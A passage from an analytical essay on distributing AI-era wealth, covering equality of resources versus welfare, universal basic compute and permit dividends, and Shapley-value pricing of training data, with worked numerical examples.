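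The same result would follow if everyone received a tradable right to three fifths of a job. People who wanted to work would buy the missing two fifths from others for $8,000. Van Parijs would pay even a surfer who never looks for work, because the surfer gives up a share of something scarce that other people want. Critics reply that people who could work but choose not to are living off those who do.

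Job rents could be a poor source of income after transformative AI. If AI left only ten of the 60 jobs and the pay stayed the same, the rents would total $200,000, or $2,000 per person. Most of the scarce and valuable resources would then be AI systems and the chips they run on, so the same argument would support taxing or sharing those instead.

### Expensive tastes

Making everyone equally well off, instead of making these corrections, would reward expensive tastes, like that of the man who wanted the whole beach. *Dworkin's Paradox* (Baek, Choi and Kim, 2012) explains that Dworkin found this inconsistent because the reasoning that justifies giving extra money to people who need wheelchairs also justifies giving it to people who are miserable without champagne. It might even justify compensating a bigot who was frustrated by living among equals. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy,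 2013) accepts a version of this criticism, that equal welfare fails to hold people responsible for their choices and preferences.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that compensation should depend on the distinction between luck and choice, not Dworkin's distinction between resources and tastes. In Cohen's view, someone who couldn't help developing an expensive taste has had bad luck, much like someone with a disability. Prices can also be bad luck, since compute costs Ana more if Ben happens to want it too. Dworkin thought that higher price was fair because it reflects what other people give up to satisfy her preferences. Cohen would compensate her unless she was responsible for the preference.

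Cohen's distinction seems more consistent, since people don't choose most of what they enjoy, but it would be much harder to apply. An official would have to find out how Ana came to like simulations and whether she could have learned to like something cheaper. Suffering from a craving also differs from believing that something is worth doing. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, considers a person whose religion causes a lot of guilt. It would be odd to compensate believers for this guilt as bad luck, because they hold their faith on the grounds that it is true.

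### Roemer's theorem

Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, argued that the two kinds of equality can't be separated. The argument starts from a story about Andrea and Bob, which Scanlon discusses. Bob gets less satisfaction from corn because he has fewer endorphins. People who want equal resources may not care how satisfied Bob is, but they should care that he has less of this hidden resource. If everything that affects welfare counts as a resource, it isn't clear what would count as a mere taste.

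Roemer turned this into a theorem in *Distributing Health* (1988), which states the conditions for a United Nations agency that divides resources among countries to help more infants survive.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The agency can't raise one country's survival rate without lowering another's |
| Monotonicity | If there are more resources, no country's survival rate falls |
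| Symmetry | Identical countries receive shares in proportion to population |
| Neutrality | Facts such as climate and politics matter only through their effect on survival |
| Consistency | After handing out some resources as planned, the agency divides the rest as planned |
| Deletion | If a country that gets nothing withdraws, the other shares don't change |
| Scope | The rule works for every technically reasonable problem |

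Only one rule meets all these conditions. The agency helps the country with the lowest survival rate until its rate matches the second lowest, then helps both, and so on. For individuals, welfare replaces survival, and the 1986 theorem requires equal welfare.

In a simplified version of the argument, there are 12 sacks of corn, and each sack would give Andrea two units of welfare or Bob one. Scope and consistency together imply that only the welfare each division would produce can matter. In a smaller problem where both could reach 8 units at once but no more, efficiency and symmetry would give them 8 each. The real problem has all the same possibilities and more, so by monotonicity neither may fall below 8. But 12 sacks can't raise one of them above 8 without pushing the other below it, so Andrea must get four sacks and Bob eight.

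Scanlon replies that these conditions assume the conclusion. Efficiency and monotonicity measure everyone's position by welfare, while a supporter of equal resources would measure it by the size of each person's bundle. The consistency condition goes further by requiring the same division in any two situations with the same effects on welfare, even if the goods are completely different. The obvious reason to accept this condition is a belief that only welfare matters.

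Scanlon would keep a list of specific resources, such as education, and defend it by appealing to interests that people share even when their tastes differ. This answers the theorem but requires an argument about what belongs on the list. Roemer concluded that anyone building a theory of justice has to consider which goods it distributes. Scanlon notes that Roemer didn't conclude that people must accept equal welfare either.

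Roemer's health example also shows that the neutrality condition ignores whether a country's problems come from bad luck or bad conduct, which many people would want to know. One country has clean water and a corrupt government that diverts aid, while another has dirty water and honest officials. If aid saves the same number of infants in both, the rule must treat them alike. In the later paper *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) defend a compromise that equalises an index combining resources and welfare.

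### Unequal AI agents

AI agents add a new kind of unequal talent. Tomašev and colleagues warn about users with weaker agents, citing early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals. Sharp and colleagues draw on some of the same research and warn that a sophisticated company agent can consistently exploit a weaker consumer agent.

Small losses could add up because agents trade so often. If Ben's agent traded his whole budget of 100 tokens 50 times and lost 1 per cent to better bargainers each time, he would have about 61 left. An auction that announced the same price to everyone would prevent these losses, since there would be nothing to negotiate. It wouldn't protect Ben in private deals between agents, such as one agent paying another to give up a holiday booking.

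A better agent may also get more out of the same resources. Suppose Ana and Ben buy their usual bundles of compute and data, but Ben's agent is only half as effective as Ana's. His bundle of 25 units of compute and 75 of data is now worth about 28 to him, instead of the 57 it would be worth with an agent like hers. He still wouldn't exchange it for her compute and data alone, but her bundle and agent together would be worth 33 to him. The division therefore fails the envy test if the agent counts as part of the bundle.

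This inequality should be easier to correct than unequal human talent. Ana can't hand over her skills, and auctioning her time would restrict her freedom. But a company can copy an AI agent, so a government could put agents in the pool or buy everyone an agent of similar quality. Auctioning the agents' time wouldn't enslave anyone, unless AI agents turn out to have interests of their own.

Giving everyone an equally good agent would still not be enough. Sharp and colleagues point out that a rich user can run thousands of agents at once, and that people with the same agent get different results depending on their skills and equipment. But they also suggest that a cheap agent may soon be good enough for everyday use, if extra capability matters little for most tasks and running costs keep falling. That would help Ben with shopping or filling in forms, but less with negotiations, where the result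 depends on how his agent compares with the other side's.

People without any agent are in the weakest position, whether they lack a connection, can't afford one, or refuse to use an agent on ethical grounds. A cash payment can replace the compute they would have bought, but it can't help if public services come to be designed as though everyone has an agent, a danger that Sharp and colleagues raise. Dworkin's approach would treat a lack of access as bad luck and an informed refusal as a choice. But if a clinic took bookings only from agents, refusing to use one would mean giving up medical care. Scanlon's list of shared interests gives a better answer, because health care matters to people whatever they think of AI, and the clinic could keep a telephone line.

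## Shares counted in compute

An equal-budget auction gives people money to bid for compute. Universal basic compute would be simpler, giving people equal amounts of the compute itself to use or sell. Its best-known advocate is Sam Altman, whose company would be one of the main suppliers. He has described three versions since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, governments would instead limit how much compute companies may build and pay people from the sale of permits to build it.

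| Proposal | What a person would hold | Could they sell it? | Who would have to honour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of GPT-7 (2024) | Use of one company's model | Yes | OpenAI |
| Division of tokens (2025) | Tokens from a worldwide pool | Yes | AI companies everywhere |
| Collective ownership (2026) | Compute, stock or something else | Undecided | Undecided |
| Plan A (2026) | A yearly payment in money | Only companies would trade the permits | The US government, while its deal with China lasts |

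### A slice, a trillion tokens or a stake

Altman suggested on the All-In podcast in May 2024 that everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute". OpenAI had not yet built GPT-7. TechSpot reported that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him on why a slice would be attractive: "You own like part of the productivity."

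A slice could mean a set number of chip-hours or a percentage of the chips that run the model, and Altman didn't say which. Either way, once OpenAI replaced GPT-7 with a better model, a slice would be a right to use old software, unless the company moved everyone to the new model.

In July 2025, Altman described a global version to the comedian Theo Von on episode *#599* (2025) of This Past Weekend. The world would set aside part of its AI capacity, measured in language-model tokens, and divide it equally among eight billion people. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, each person would get a trillion tokens and could trade, pool or sell them. Altman called it a "crazy idea" (Harvey, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, 2025).

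Altman preferred this to a monthly payment because he wanted people to own something that would "compound and get more valuable over time". A fixed number of tokens would lose value as tokens got cheaper. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $1 million. Eight billion such allotments would cost $8 quadrillion, or 80 times a world output of $100 trillion, so nobody could keep the promise. If the price then fell 13-fold a year, each allotment would be worth about $5,900 after two years and $35 after four. Unlike a fixed number of tokens, a fixed percentage of the world's computing capacity could compound, because that capacity is growing.

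By 2026 Altman had less faith in a basic income. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him proposing "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". The choice between compute and company stock matters a great deal. Stockholders own part of what is left after a company has paid its costs, and courts have long experience of protecting them. People who own compute need somebody to keep running the machines and paying for the electricity. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would avoid this problem because it would hold ordinary investments.

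### Permits and a citizen's dividend

*AI 2040* is a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Its authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

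Under the plan, countries cap their total production of compute and robots, and companies need permits to build either. In a passage that Growiec and colleagues quote, governments auction these permits and let companies trade them. Most of the American permit revenue goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend".

An invented example shows where the money comes from. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and install. The most profitable chip would earn its owner $40,000, and each additional million chips lowers the next chip's earnings by $3,000. Without a cap, companies would build ten million chips, because the last one would earn only what it cost. If the government allows only five million, the last chip earns $25,000. Companies will then pay $15,000 for each chip's permit, and selling five million permits raises $75 billion.

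The revenue exists because the cap makes compute scarce. Society gives up the $37.5 billion that the missing five million chips would have earned beyond their cost. Plan A proposes the cap for safety, so this loss may be acceptable under the plan. But a government that pays people out of permit revenue has a reason to keep chips scarce even when it is safe to build more. In the example, a cap of eight million would raise only $48 billion. If researchers showed that eight million chips were harmless, the government would have to cut the dividend by more than a third to allow them, and voters who lived on the dividend might well object.

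Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a tax on machines combined with a basic income. They see one advantage over an ordinary tax, since companies pay before they build anything and so have fewer chances to hide it. The machines would still belong to a small number of owners.

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each* reports that the dividend in the scenario is $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Two of the scenario's authors discuss the 2035 and 2040 figures on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. For roughly 265 million American adults, the 2032 payment totals about $12 trillion, about what all American workers earned in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, gives somewhat different figures of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.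 It explains that the plan ties the dividend to compute because most goods become so cheap in the scenario.

Economic growth alone can't explain these figures. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario use the permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Output could then grow at most eightfold between 2032 and 2035, while Benzinga's dividend grows 22-fold. Unless changing prices distort the comparison, the dividend's share of output must nearly triple by 2035. That is conceivable in a country where only 8 per cent of people have paid jobs, as in the scenario's 2036 and 2037, but it would require a political decision as well as more chips. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that critics also dispute the growth, because they doubt the plan's assumptions about how much automated research would achieve and how fast AI would spread.

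People elsewhere would get far less. Benzinga reports that about four billion adults outside the United States and China would receive an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. (China would have its own boom.) The initial $1,200 would more than double the income of the farmer on $1,000 a year. But by 2035, an American would receive a hundred times as much as the farmer. Contribution might justify part of that gap, but common ownership or need could not.

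The dividend would also depend on the deal with China. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. If the deal broke down, the plan is for countries to destroy the data centres they had built since signing, so that nobody could use the extra compute in a new race. The dividend would then lose its source of revenue at a time when most people had no wages.

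### Four units over two years

The proposals use different units, and amounts that are equivalent today soon stop being equivalent. If someone receives $1,000 worth of compute this year and "the same grant" two years later, that could mean the same number of tokens at a fixed quality, the same number of operations, the same fraction of the world's compute, or the same fraction of the revenue from compute.

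Comparing them requires four trends. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that better algorithms cut the operations needed for the same result to about a sixth each year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). The price of chips per operation falls by 30 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Growiec and colleagues cite a doubling every six months in the computing power that goes into leading AI models. The table assumes that the world's stock of compute grows at that rate, which is 16-fold in two years, and that the cost of renting compute follows the price of chips.

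| Unit of the grant | Share of the world's compute after two years | Market value after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens, fixed quality | 1/576 of the original share | $6 |
| Fixed operations | 1/16 of the original share | $490 |
| Fixed fraction of all compute | Unchanged | $7,840 |
| Fixed fraction of compute revenue | None, since it pays in money | $7,840 |

After two thirteenfold falls, the tokens sell for 1/169 of their original price. They are still as useful to somebody who wants a contract checked or a letter translated. People lose if they meant to sell their tokens or if they compete with rivals whose AI has improved. Astral Codex Ten gives a faster fall in token prices, 98 per cent a year, which would leave the grant worth less than a dollar.

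A company that promised tokens would therefore soon be able to supply them for almost nothing. It could save even more if the promise didn't specify quality. Altman explained in remarks published as Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* that the cost depends on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does. A company that owed everyone a trillion tokens of unspecified quality could supply them all from its smallest model. Someone would have to define the quality, perhaps by a test score, and check that the company kept to it.

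A fixed number of operations holds its value better. Thanks to better algorithms, the same operations do 36 times as much work after two years. Yet the holder's share of the world's compute has fallen to a sixteenth. Someone who uses AI for homework or bookkeeping would be delighted with this grant. It would be less satisfactory for someone whose agent has to bargain with a company's agents, since the company could have 16 times as much compute as before. (The estimates don't quite fit together. Sixfold gains in efficiency and a 30 per cent fall in chip prices would make AI about 8.6 times cheaper each year instead of 13. Lower profit margins might explain the rest, or the estimates may cover different tasks.)

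A fixed fraction of all compute grows as fast as the total. After two years it provides 16 times as many operations, and the price per operation is about half what it was. Because the quantity quadruples each year, the value of the share would fall only if the price of compute dropped by more than 75 per cent a year.

Somebody must supply the extra compute. If the public held a tenth of the world's compute, whoever built a new data centre would have to hand over a tenth of it. Like Sanders's levy on the stock of new companies, that would discourage some investment.

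Dividing up all compute also requires knowing how much exists, while granting a fixed number of tokens or operations does not. Companies currently have no general duty to disclose how much they have, but under Plan A inspectors would try to register every AI chip. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would be accurate enough for a fair division.

A fraction of revenue is worth the same as a fraction of compute as long as companies rent out all their compute at market prices. But a company may use its own chips to train its models and run its products, and those chips earn no rental revenue. Suppose companies rent out half of their compute when the scheme starts and only a quarter two years later. The payment would be $3,920 instead of $7,840, although the world had just as much compute. A government could prevent this by counting internal use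 at the market price. Plan A avoids the problem because a company needs a permit for each chip, whoever uses it.

### Why most people would sell

A trillion tokens is far more than anybody could read. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 58 million tokens a year, so the allotment would last about 17,000 years. Agents working unattended could use much more, but only if their owner had enough worthwhile tasks to give them. Most people have more urgent needs, such as rent, which Weeks points out nobody can pay with compute.

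Suppose the translator, whose income AI has cut to $20,000 a year, receives compute that costs $1,000 to supply. The translator values the first $100 worth at full price, because it is useful for drafts and bookkeeping, and values the rest at only 20 cents on the dollar. If a dealer pays 80 cents on the dollar, the translator can sell the other $900 worth for $720, so the grant is worth $820. If the law prohibited sales, the grant would be worth $280. The same $1,000 in cash would be worth the full amount, because the translator could spend $100 of it on compute and keep the rest.

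The dealer's discount could be much larger if billions of people were selling and only a few companies were buying. Sellers couldn't wait for a better offer, because a chip-hour that isn't used today is lost. Compute would also be a poor currency to save, although Altman predicted in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that it would be "the currency of the future". A company could issue vouchers for future use, but on the trends above, a voucher for a chip-hour would lose 30 per cent of its value each year, and a voucher for tokens about 92 per cent. If many people redeemed saved vouchers at once, the company might not have enough chips to honour them.

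Pooling would help recipients get a better price. A town of 10,000 people could sell its compute as one lot and bargain with several buyers, or a public agency could do so for a whole country. The agency would then distribute cash, and most recipients would never receive the compute itself.

### Selling one year or every year

Someone who sells this year's compute gets another grant next year, but selling the right to receive compute every year is as permanent as selling stock. If the trends above continue, a fixed fraction of the world's compute worth $1,000 this year would be worth $7,840 annually in two years. Someone in debt might sell the permanent right for $5,000 and lose more than that in a single later year.

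Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer their holdings or accumulate other people's. The same reasoning applies to a permanent right to compute. A ban on selling the right would also have to cover borrowing against it, since a lender could otherwise take the compute as repayment. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that American law already bars people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions, and suggest that governments might restrict borrowing against a basic income too.

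It is harder to decide whether people should be free to sell each year's compute. Trammell and Ho, who work at Epoch AI, compare this kind of question to the choice between giving poor people cash or food stamps. They give three possible reasons for a government to give people capital instead of cash. One is that people who are used to always being able to earn a wage might save too little of the cash or invest it badly. This is a reason to protect the permanent right, but not to make the translator keep $900 worth of unwanted compute.

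Another reason is that concentrated ownership may harm everyone else. In a world of self-replicating drones, Trammell and Ho write, the richest people might use their machines to gain undue political power. Widespread ownership could protect even people who own nothing, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect neighbours from oppression. This concern supports some limit on yearly sales, because a company that bought everyone's compute each January would control it as fully as if it owned the chips.

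Owning compute doesn't protect people if someone else runs the data centre. To give owners control, Trammell and Ho consider "kill switches", which would let each owner redirect, shut down or even destroy a machine. Owners could then exert pressure by switching off their share, much as workers do by going on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that putting such devices into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. A safer compromise might let people rent out their compute for a year at a time, with the right to refuse certain uses. A public agency could also limit how much it rents to any one buyer.

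Their remaining reason is that governments can sometimes do things more cheaply on a large scale. Small owners may be unable to invest in private companies or coordinate their votes, whereas a public fund could do both. For compute, this is a reason to prefer a public agency to eight billion separate accounts.

### Whether cash would serve better

Weeks also argues for cash on political grounds. People can spend it on anything, including a campaign against the companies whose taxes paid for it. An elected legislature decides how much to pay, and voters can replace its members, whereas a company that supplies compute would deal with the same people as customers. Altman made much the same case for cash in the 2024 podcast where he suggested universal basic compute, saying that if "you could just give people money, they would make good decisions".

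Trials of cash payments have been fairly encouraging. Weeks describes one in Stockton, California, which gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. In the first year, full-time employment among them rose more than twice as fast as in a comparison group. A larger trial that Altman helped to fund paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent more on health care and education, but an early improvement in well-being faded by the second year. As Weeks says, these trials can't show what would happen if a whole country received such payments indefinitely while jobs were disappearing.

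Some people fear that governments would stop paying once they no longer needed anyone's labour. Trammell and Ho take this seriously but point out that rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. Universal basic compute wouldn't remove the danger, because a government that could cancel a payment could also order a data centre to close an account, and a company could close one without asking anyone.

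Cash payments could also easily be set as a fixed fraction of compute revenue. Each person's payment would then grow with the industry, and nobody would have to sell anything. This would also protect people from increases in the price of compute. If the price rose tenfold while the quantity sold stayed the same, revenue would rise tenfold too, so the payment would still buy as much compute as before. A payment fixed in dollars would buy only a tenth as much.

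That protection fails when compute isn't for sale. At the infrastructure summit, Altman warned that if OpenAI didn't have enough capacity, either it couldn't sell any more or the price would rise until AI went to the rich. A company might also serve its largest customers first, or keep its best model for itself. A legal right to a certain amount of service would then help people more than money they couldn't spend on it. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 compares access to AI with literacy and electricity, which suggests a similar idea.

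A fixed number of tokens at a fixed quality is a sensible unit for a guaranteed minimum of this kind, although it is the worst of the four units for sharing wealth. People need the service to keep working, and a fall in the tokens' market price wouldn't matter to them. The guarantee would also get cheaper to provide. If a basic allotment cost $100 a person in the first year, the same service would cost about 60 cents two years later, and the government could use the savings to raise the quality.

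## Shares counted in data

The public supplies much of the data that trains AI by writing articles, posting photographs and correcting chatbots' mistakes. A share counted in data would pay people for what they supplied. Unlike an equal grant of compute, it would depend on contribution, so somebody would have to work out what each person's data is worth.

### Wages, dividends and royalties

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) objected to companies treating data as capital gathered by watching willing users, because it is partly the product of those users' work. Since users earn nothing from their data, they have little reason to supply good data, and the gains go to a few companies. Paying wages for data could correct this, but the dominant buyers profit from getting it free, so the paper's co-authors looked to competition, regulation or a "data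 labor movement" to counter these buyers. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, suggested in a Brookings Institution article that paid data work might also give people income and meaning if many traditional jobs disappeared.

A data dividend is less like a wage because it shares the profits of AI with the people whose data the systems depend on, whether or not they meant to do any work. Royalties pay only the owner of a particular text or picture, when it helps an AI system produce something.

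Publishers have an urgent interest in royalties because AI summaries are taking away their readers. According to figures in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), people click through to a website in 8 per cent of searches that show an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that don't. Cloudflare and Amazon now let publishers charge AI companies for access to their pages. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that would pay publishers for the value their content delivers, but left open how to calculate that value.

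Paying by the word, though simple, would reward length and repetition, and anyone with a chatbot could produce unlimited text. Most researchers have turned instead to a formula for dividing a joint gain.

### The Shapley value

The formula, called the Shapley value, comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If contributors join a project one at a time and each receives the value they add on arrival, their shares depend on the order in which they join. The Shapley value is each contributor's average share over every possible order.

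Suppose A and B hold nearly identical data, worth 60 to an AI company whether it has one set or both. C's data is worth 30 alone, and combining it with A's, B's or both gives a dataset worth 100.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
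| Average | 31.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 |

With many contributors, a formula is quicker than listing the orders. If v(S) is the value of the data held by a group S, and there are n contributors in all, then contributor i receives

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of people in it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For C, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for A alone, 1/6 for B alone and 1/3 for A and B together. C's share is therefore 30/3 + 40/6 + 40/6 + 40/3, or 36.7.

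A more obvious rule would pay each person what the company would lose without them. That gives C 40 and the other two nothing, since the company would lose nothing by dropping either A or B alone. Yet if it dropped both, it would lose 70. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, reject this rule for royalties because duplicates are so common in training data.

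Shapley proved that only one formula for dividing value meets four conditions. It divides the whole value, gives equal shares for equal contributions, gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything, and makes each person's share for combined tasks equal the sum of their shares for the separate tasks. These conditions don't establish that people deserve what they happen to add.

Now suppose the company develops a better model, which gets 95 from A's data alone, B's data alone, or both together. Everything else stays the same, including the total of 100.

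| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, old model | 31.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Loss without that person, old model | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley value, better model | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| Loss without that person, better model | 0 | 0 | 5 |

C's share falls by almost two thirds, though C's data hasn't changed and is as useful on its own as before. The benchmark still gives a definite answer, but C could hardly have planned for the change. C would earn as much as before only if the better model also raised the value of C's data combined with A's or B's from 100 to 135.

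Contributors can also manipulate the formula. Without B's data, A would get 65 under the old model and C would get 35. If A then registered the same data a second time under the name B, the two names would get 63.3 between them, so A would lose slightly. Under the better model, a second name would raise A's income from 82.5 to 86.7, and ten names would raise it to 92.7. Copying helps A in this case because A's and C's data now overlap, so C's data adds little once any copy of A's is included. Wang and colleagues admit that their royalty scheme is open to this kind of copying.

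### Estimating the value of real data

In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley formula to machine learning and called the method Data Shapley. They measured the value of a group's data by the performance of a model trained on it. An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group, which for 30 publishers means more than a billion models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of language-model research, divides current methods into faster approximations and substitutes that require no training.

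One approximation is to try only some of the orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) tries 64 random orders, trains small stand-in models instead of the real one, and stores each result in case the same group comes up again. With 30 publishers, this still requires training up to about 1,900 small models.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. A model learns in many small steps, and each training text pushes its internal numbers in some direction, known as the text's gradient. At every step, the method compares that direction with the one that would improve the model's predictions on a chosen test text. The simplest version credits the training text with

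η × (g_text · g_test),

where η is the size of the step and the product of the two gradients is larger the more closely they point the same way. Adding up the credits over all the steps gives the text's value.

They tried this on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, which takes about four days to train on a single chip. The simplest version of the method added almost nothing to the training time, while a more accurate one roughly doubled it. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative values. Without those texts, the model needed around 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test performance, so the values measure something useful. They also changed during training. For a test text about mathematics, general web pages helped at first but soon stopped mattering.

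In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate how a larger model's output would change if a given text had been left out of its training data. They ran their method on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a collection of a billion tokens. The method processed data up to 6,500 times faster than the only earlier one that could run at that scale. Scoring all of a large model's training data can still cost more than $1 million, though a company can store the results and reuse them. Because the method approximates the effect of removing each text on its own, it can undervalue duplicates like A's and B's.

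Wang, Deng and colleagues tested royalties for data owners. They valued a group of owners' data by how likely a model trained on it would be to produce the same picture or text as the full model. Each owner's share of the royalties is their Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values set to zero. In one test, the four owners' data were paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the largest royalty went to the artist whose style the picture imitated. In a test with text, a collection of medical abstracts earned the most when the model produced a medical abstract, and proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

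When Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, whose designs none of the four data owners had supplied, the scheme split the royalty almost equally among the owners (Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google). The researchers treat this as a sign of even-handedness, but a rule that always pays out the whole pool will reward owners who contributed almost nothing. It would be fairer to shrink the pool when the owners' data adds little.

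Royalties are easier to calculate when an AI system searches the web, because each answer draws on only a few sources. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) matches the quality of an exact Shapley calculation on such answers, using as little as one-ninth of the resources of earlier methods that are equally accurate.

Mobius and colleagues examined AI answers to 1,974 searches about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. They broke news articles into separate facts and comments, and found that an average of 22.4 publishers had carried each one cited in the answers. A payment rule could split the money equally among those publishers, pay only the first to report the fact, or favour publishers whose information completes an answer. Mobius and colleagues show that each of these is a Shapley value under different assumptions. For example, if A, B and C published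 in that order, paying by date would give them 60, 0 and 40, as in the first row of the table of orders.

Established outlets with large newsrooms received 42 per cent of the money under equal splitting and between 46 and 50 per cent when only the first publisher got paid. Paying only the first publisher rewards original reporting but also moves money from small publishers to a few large ones. The choice of rule mattered only when the system checked all the news coverage. When it checked only the articles it had retrieved for each answer, 86 per cent of the facts seemed to come from a single publisher, and every rule gave almost the same result. An AI company that kept no wider record could therefore pay a publisher that had copied a story without knowing who first reported it.

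### How much the rankings change

Training involves chance because a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, determines the model's initial state and the order in which it sees the data. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued the same images five times, changing only the seed. They ranked the images by Shapley value and by how much performance fell without each image. The average correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley rankings and 0.001 for the other rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Payments based on either ranking would have depended almost entirely on chance.

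Wang and Jia recommend another formula, the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group the same weight and is much less sensitive to chance. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total value, so a company would have to rescale them before dividing money.

Averaging over many runs would also reduce the noise, but it would be very expensive. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss, a standard measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs of a 300-million-parameter language model on the same data. If one author's books improved the loss by 0.001, a company would need roughly 500 runs with the books and 500 without them to measure the effect to within about half its size. Larger models have the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that test accuracy varied greatly among models with 1.3 billion parameters,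 even when they saw the same data in the same order.

Routine decisions about preparing data can change the rankings as well. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) removed some entries from nine tables of data and tried 12 ways of dealing with the gaps. Each way produced a significantly different ranking of the records. In one comparison, the correlation between two rankings was only 0.32. They conclude that these scores may be unsuitable for setting prices. Their tests used simple prediction models, so the effect may differ in size for language models. But companies that train language models also filter and clean their data in many ways.

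Rankings of whole collections seem to be more stable. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text. They found that a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 1/175 of the compute, generally responded to a change of collection much as a model with 760 million parameters did. Agreement was high on four of six tests and weaker on the other two, both question-answering tests. This supports using small models to estimate what a large publisher's archive is worth, though even the study's larger models were far smaller than today's commercial ones.

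Better measurement can't settle every disagreement about data shares, because influence can be measured in one training run or averaged over many. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, points out that data has more influence when a model sees it later. If two novelists write equally useful books, a random shuffle of the training data could give one book more influence on the finished model by placing it later. A royalty based on that run would pay the luckier novelist more. A royalty based on the average over many reshuffled runs would pay them equally, but most of those runs would produce models that nobody uses.

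### One person among millions

Even a perfect measurement would show that most people's data adds very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) concludes that people who generate data capture almost none of its value, partly because each person's data adds so little to everyone else's.

Suppose 100 million people supply similar data, and data from n million people is worth $10 billion × n/(n + 1). Data from the first million people is worth $5 billion, and data from all 100 million is worth $9.9 billion.

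| People who withdraw together | Company's loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.98 | $0.98 |
| 50 million | $97 million | $1.94 |
| 90 million | $810 million | $9.00 |
| 99 million | $4.9 billion | $49.50 |
| All 100 million | $9.9 billion | $99.00 |

The company would never pay one person more than 98 cents to stay, even though each person's data is worth $99 on average. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that companies exploit individuals' weak bargaining position through billions of small exchanges of data for services, and that people should bargain over information as groups. Likewise, A and B can each demand nothing alone, but together they could withhold 70 of the 100.

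Judging by the table, a union of ordinary users would need almost everyone to join. A union of 50 million, half of all contributors, could justify demanding only $1.94 per member. A smaller group, such as most of the translators who work in a rare language, has a better chance if nobody else can supply what it has. It would also have to bargain over new data, because a strike doesn't erase what a company has already copied.

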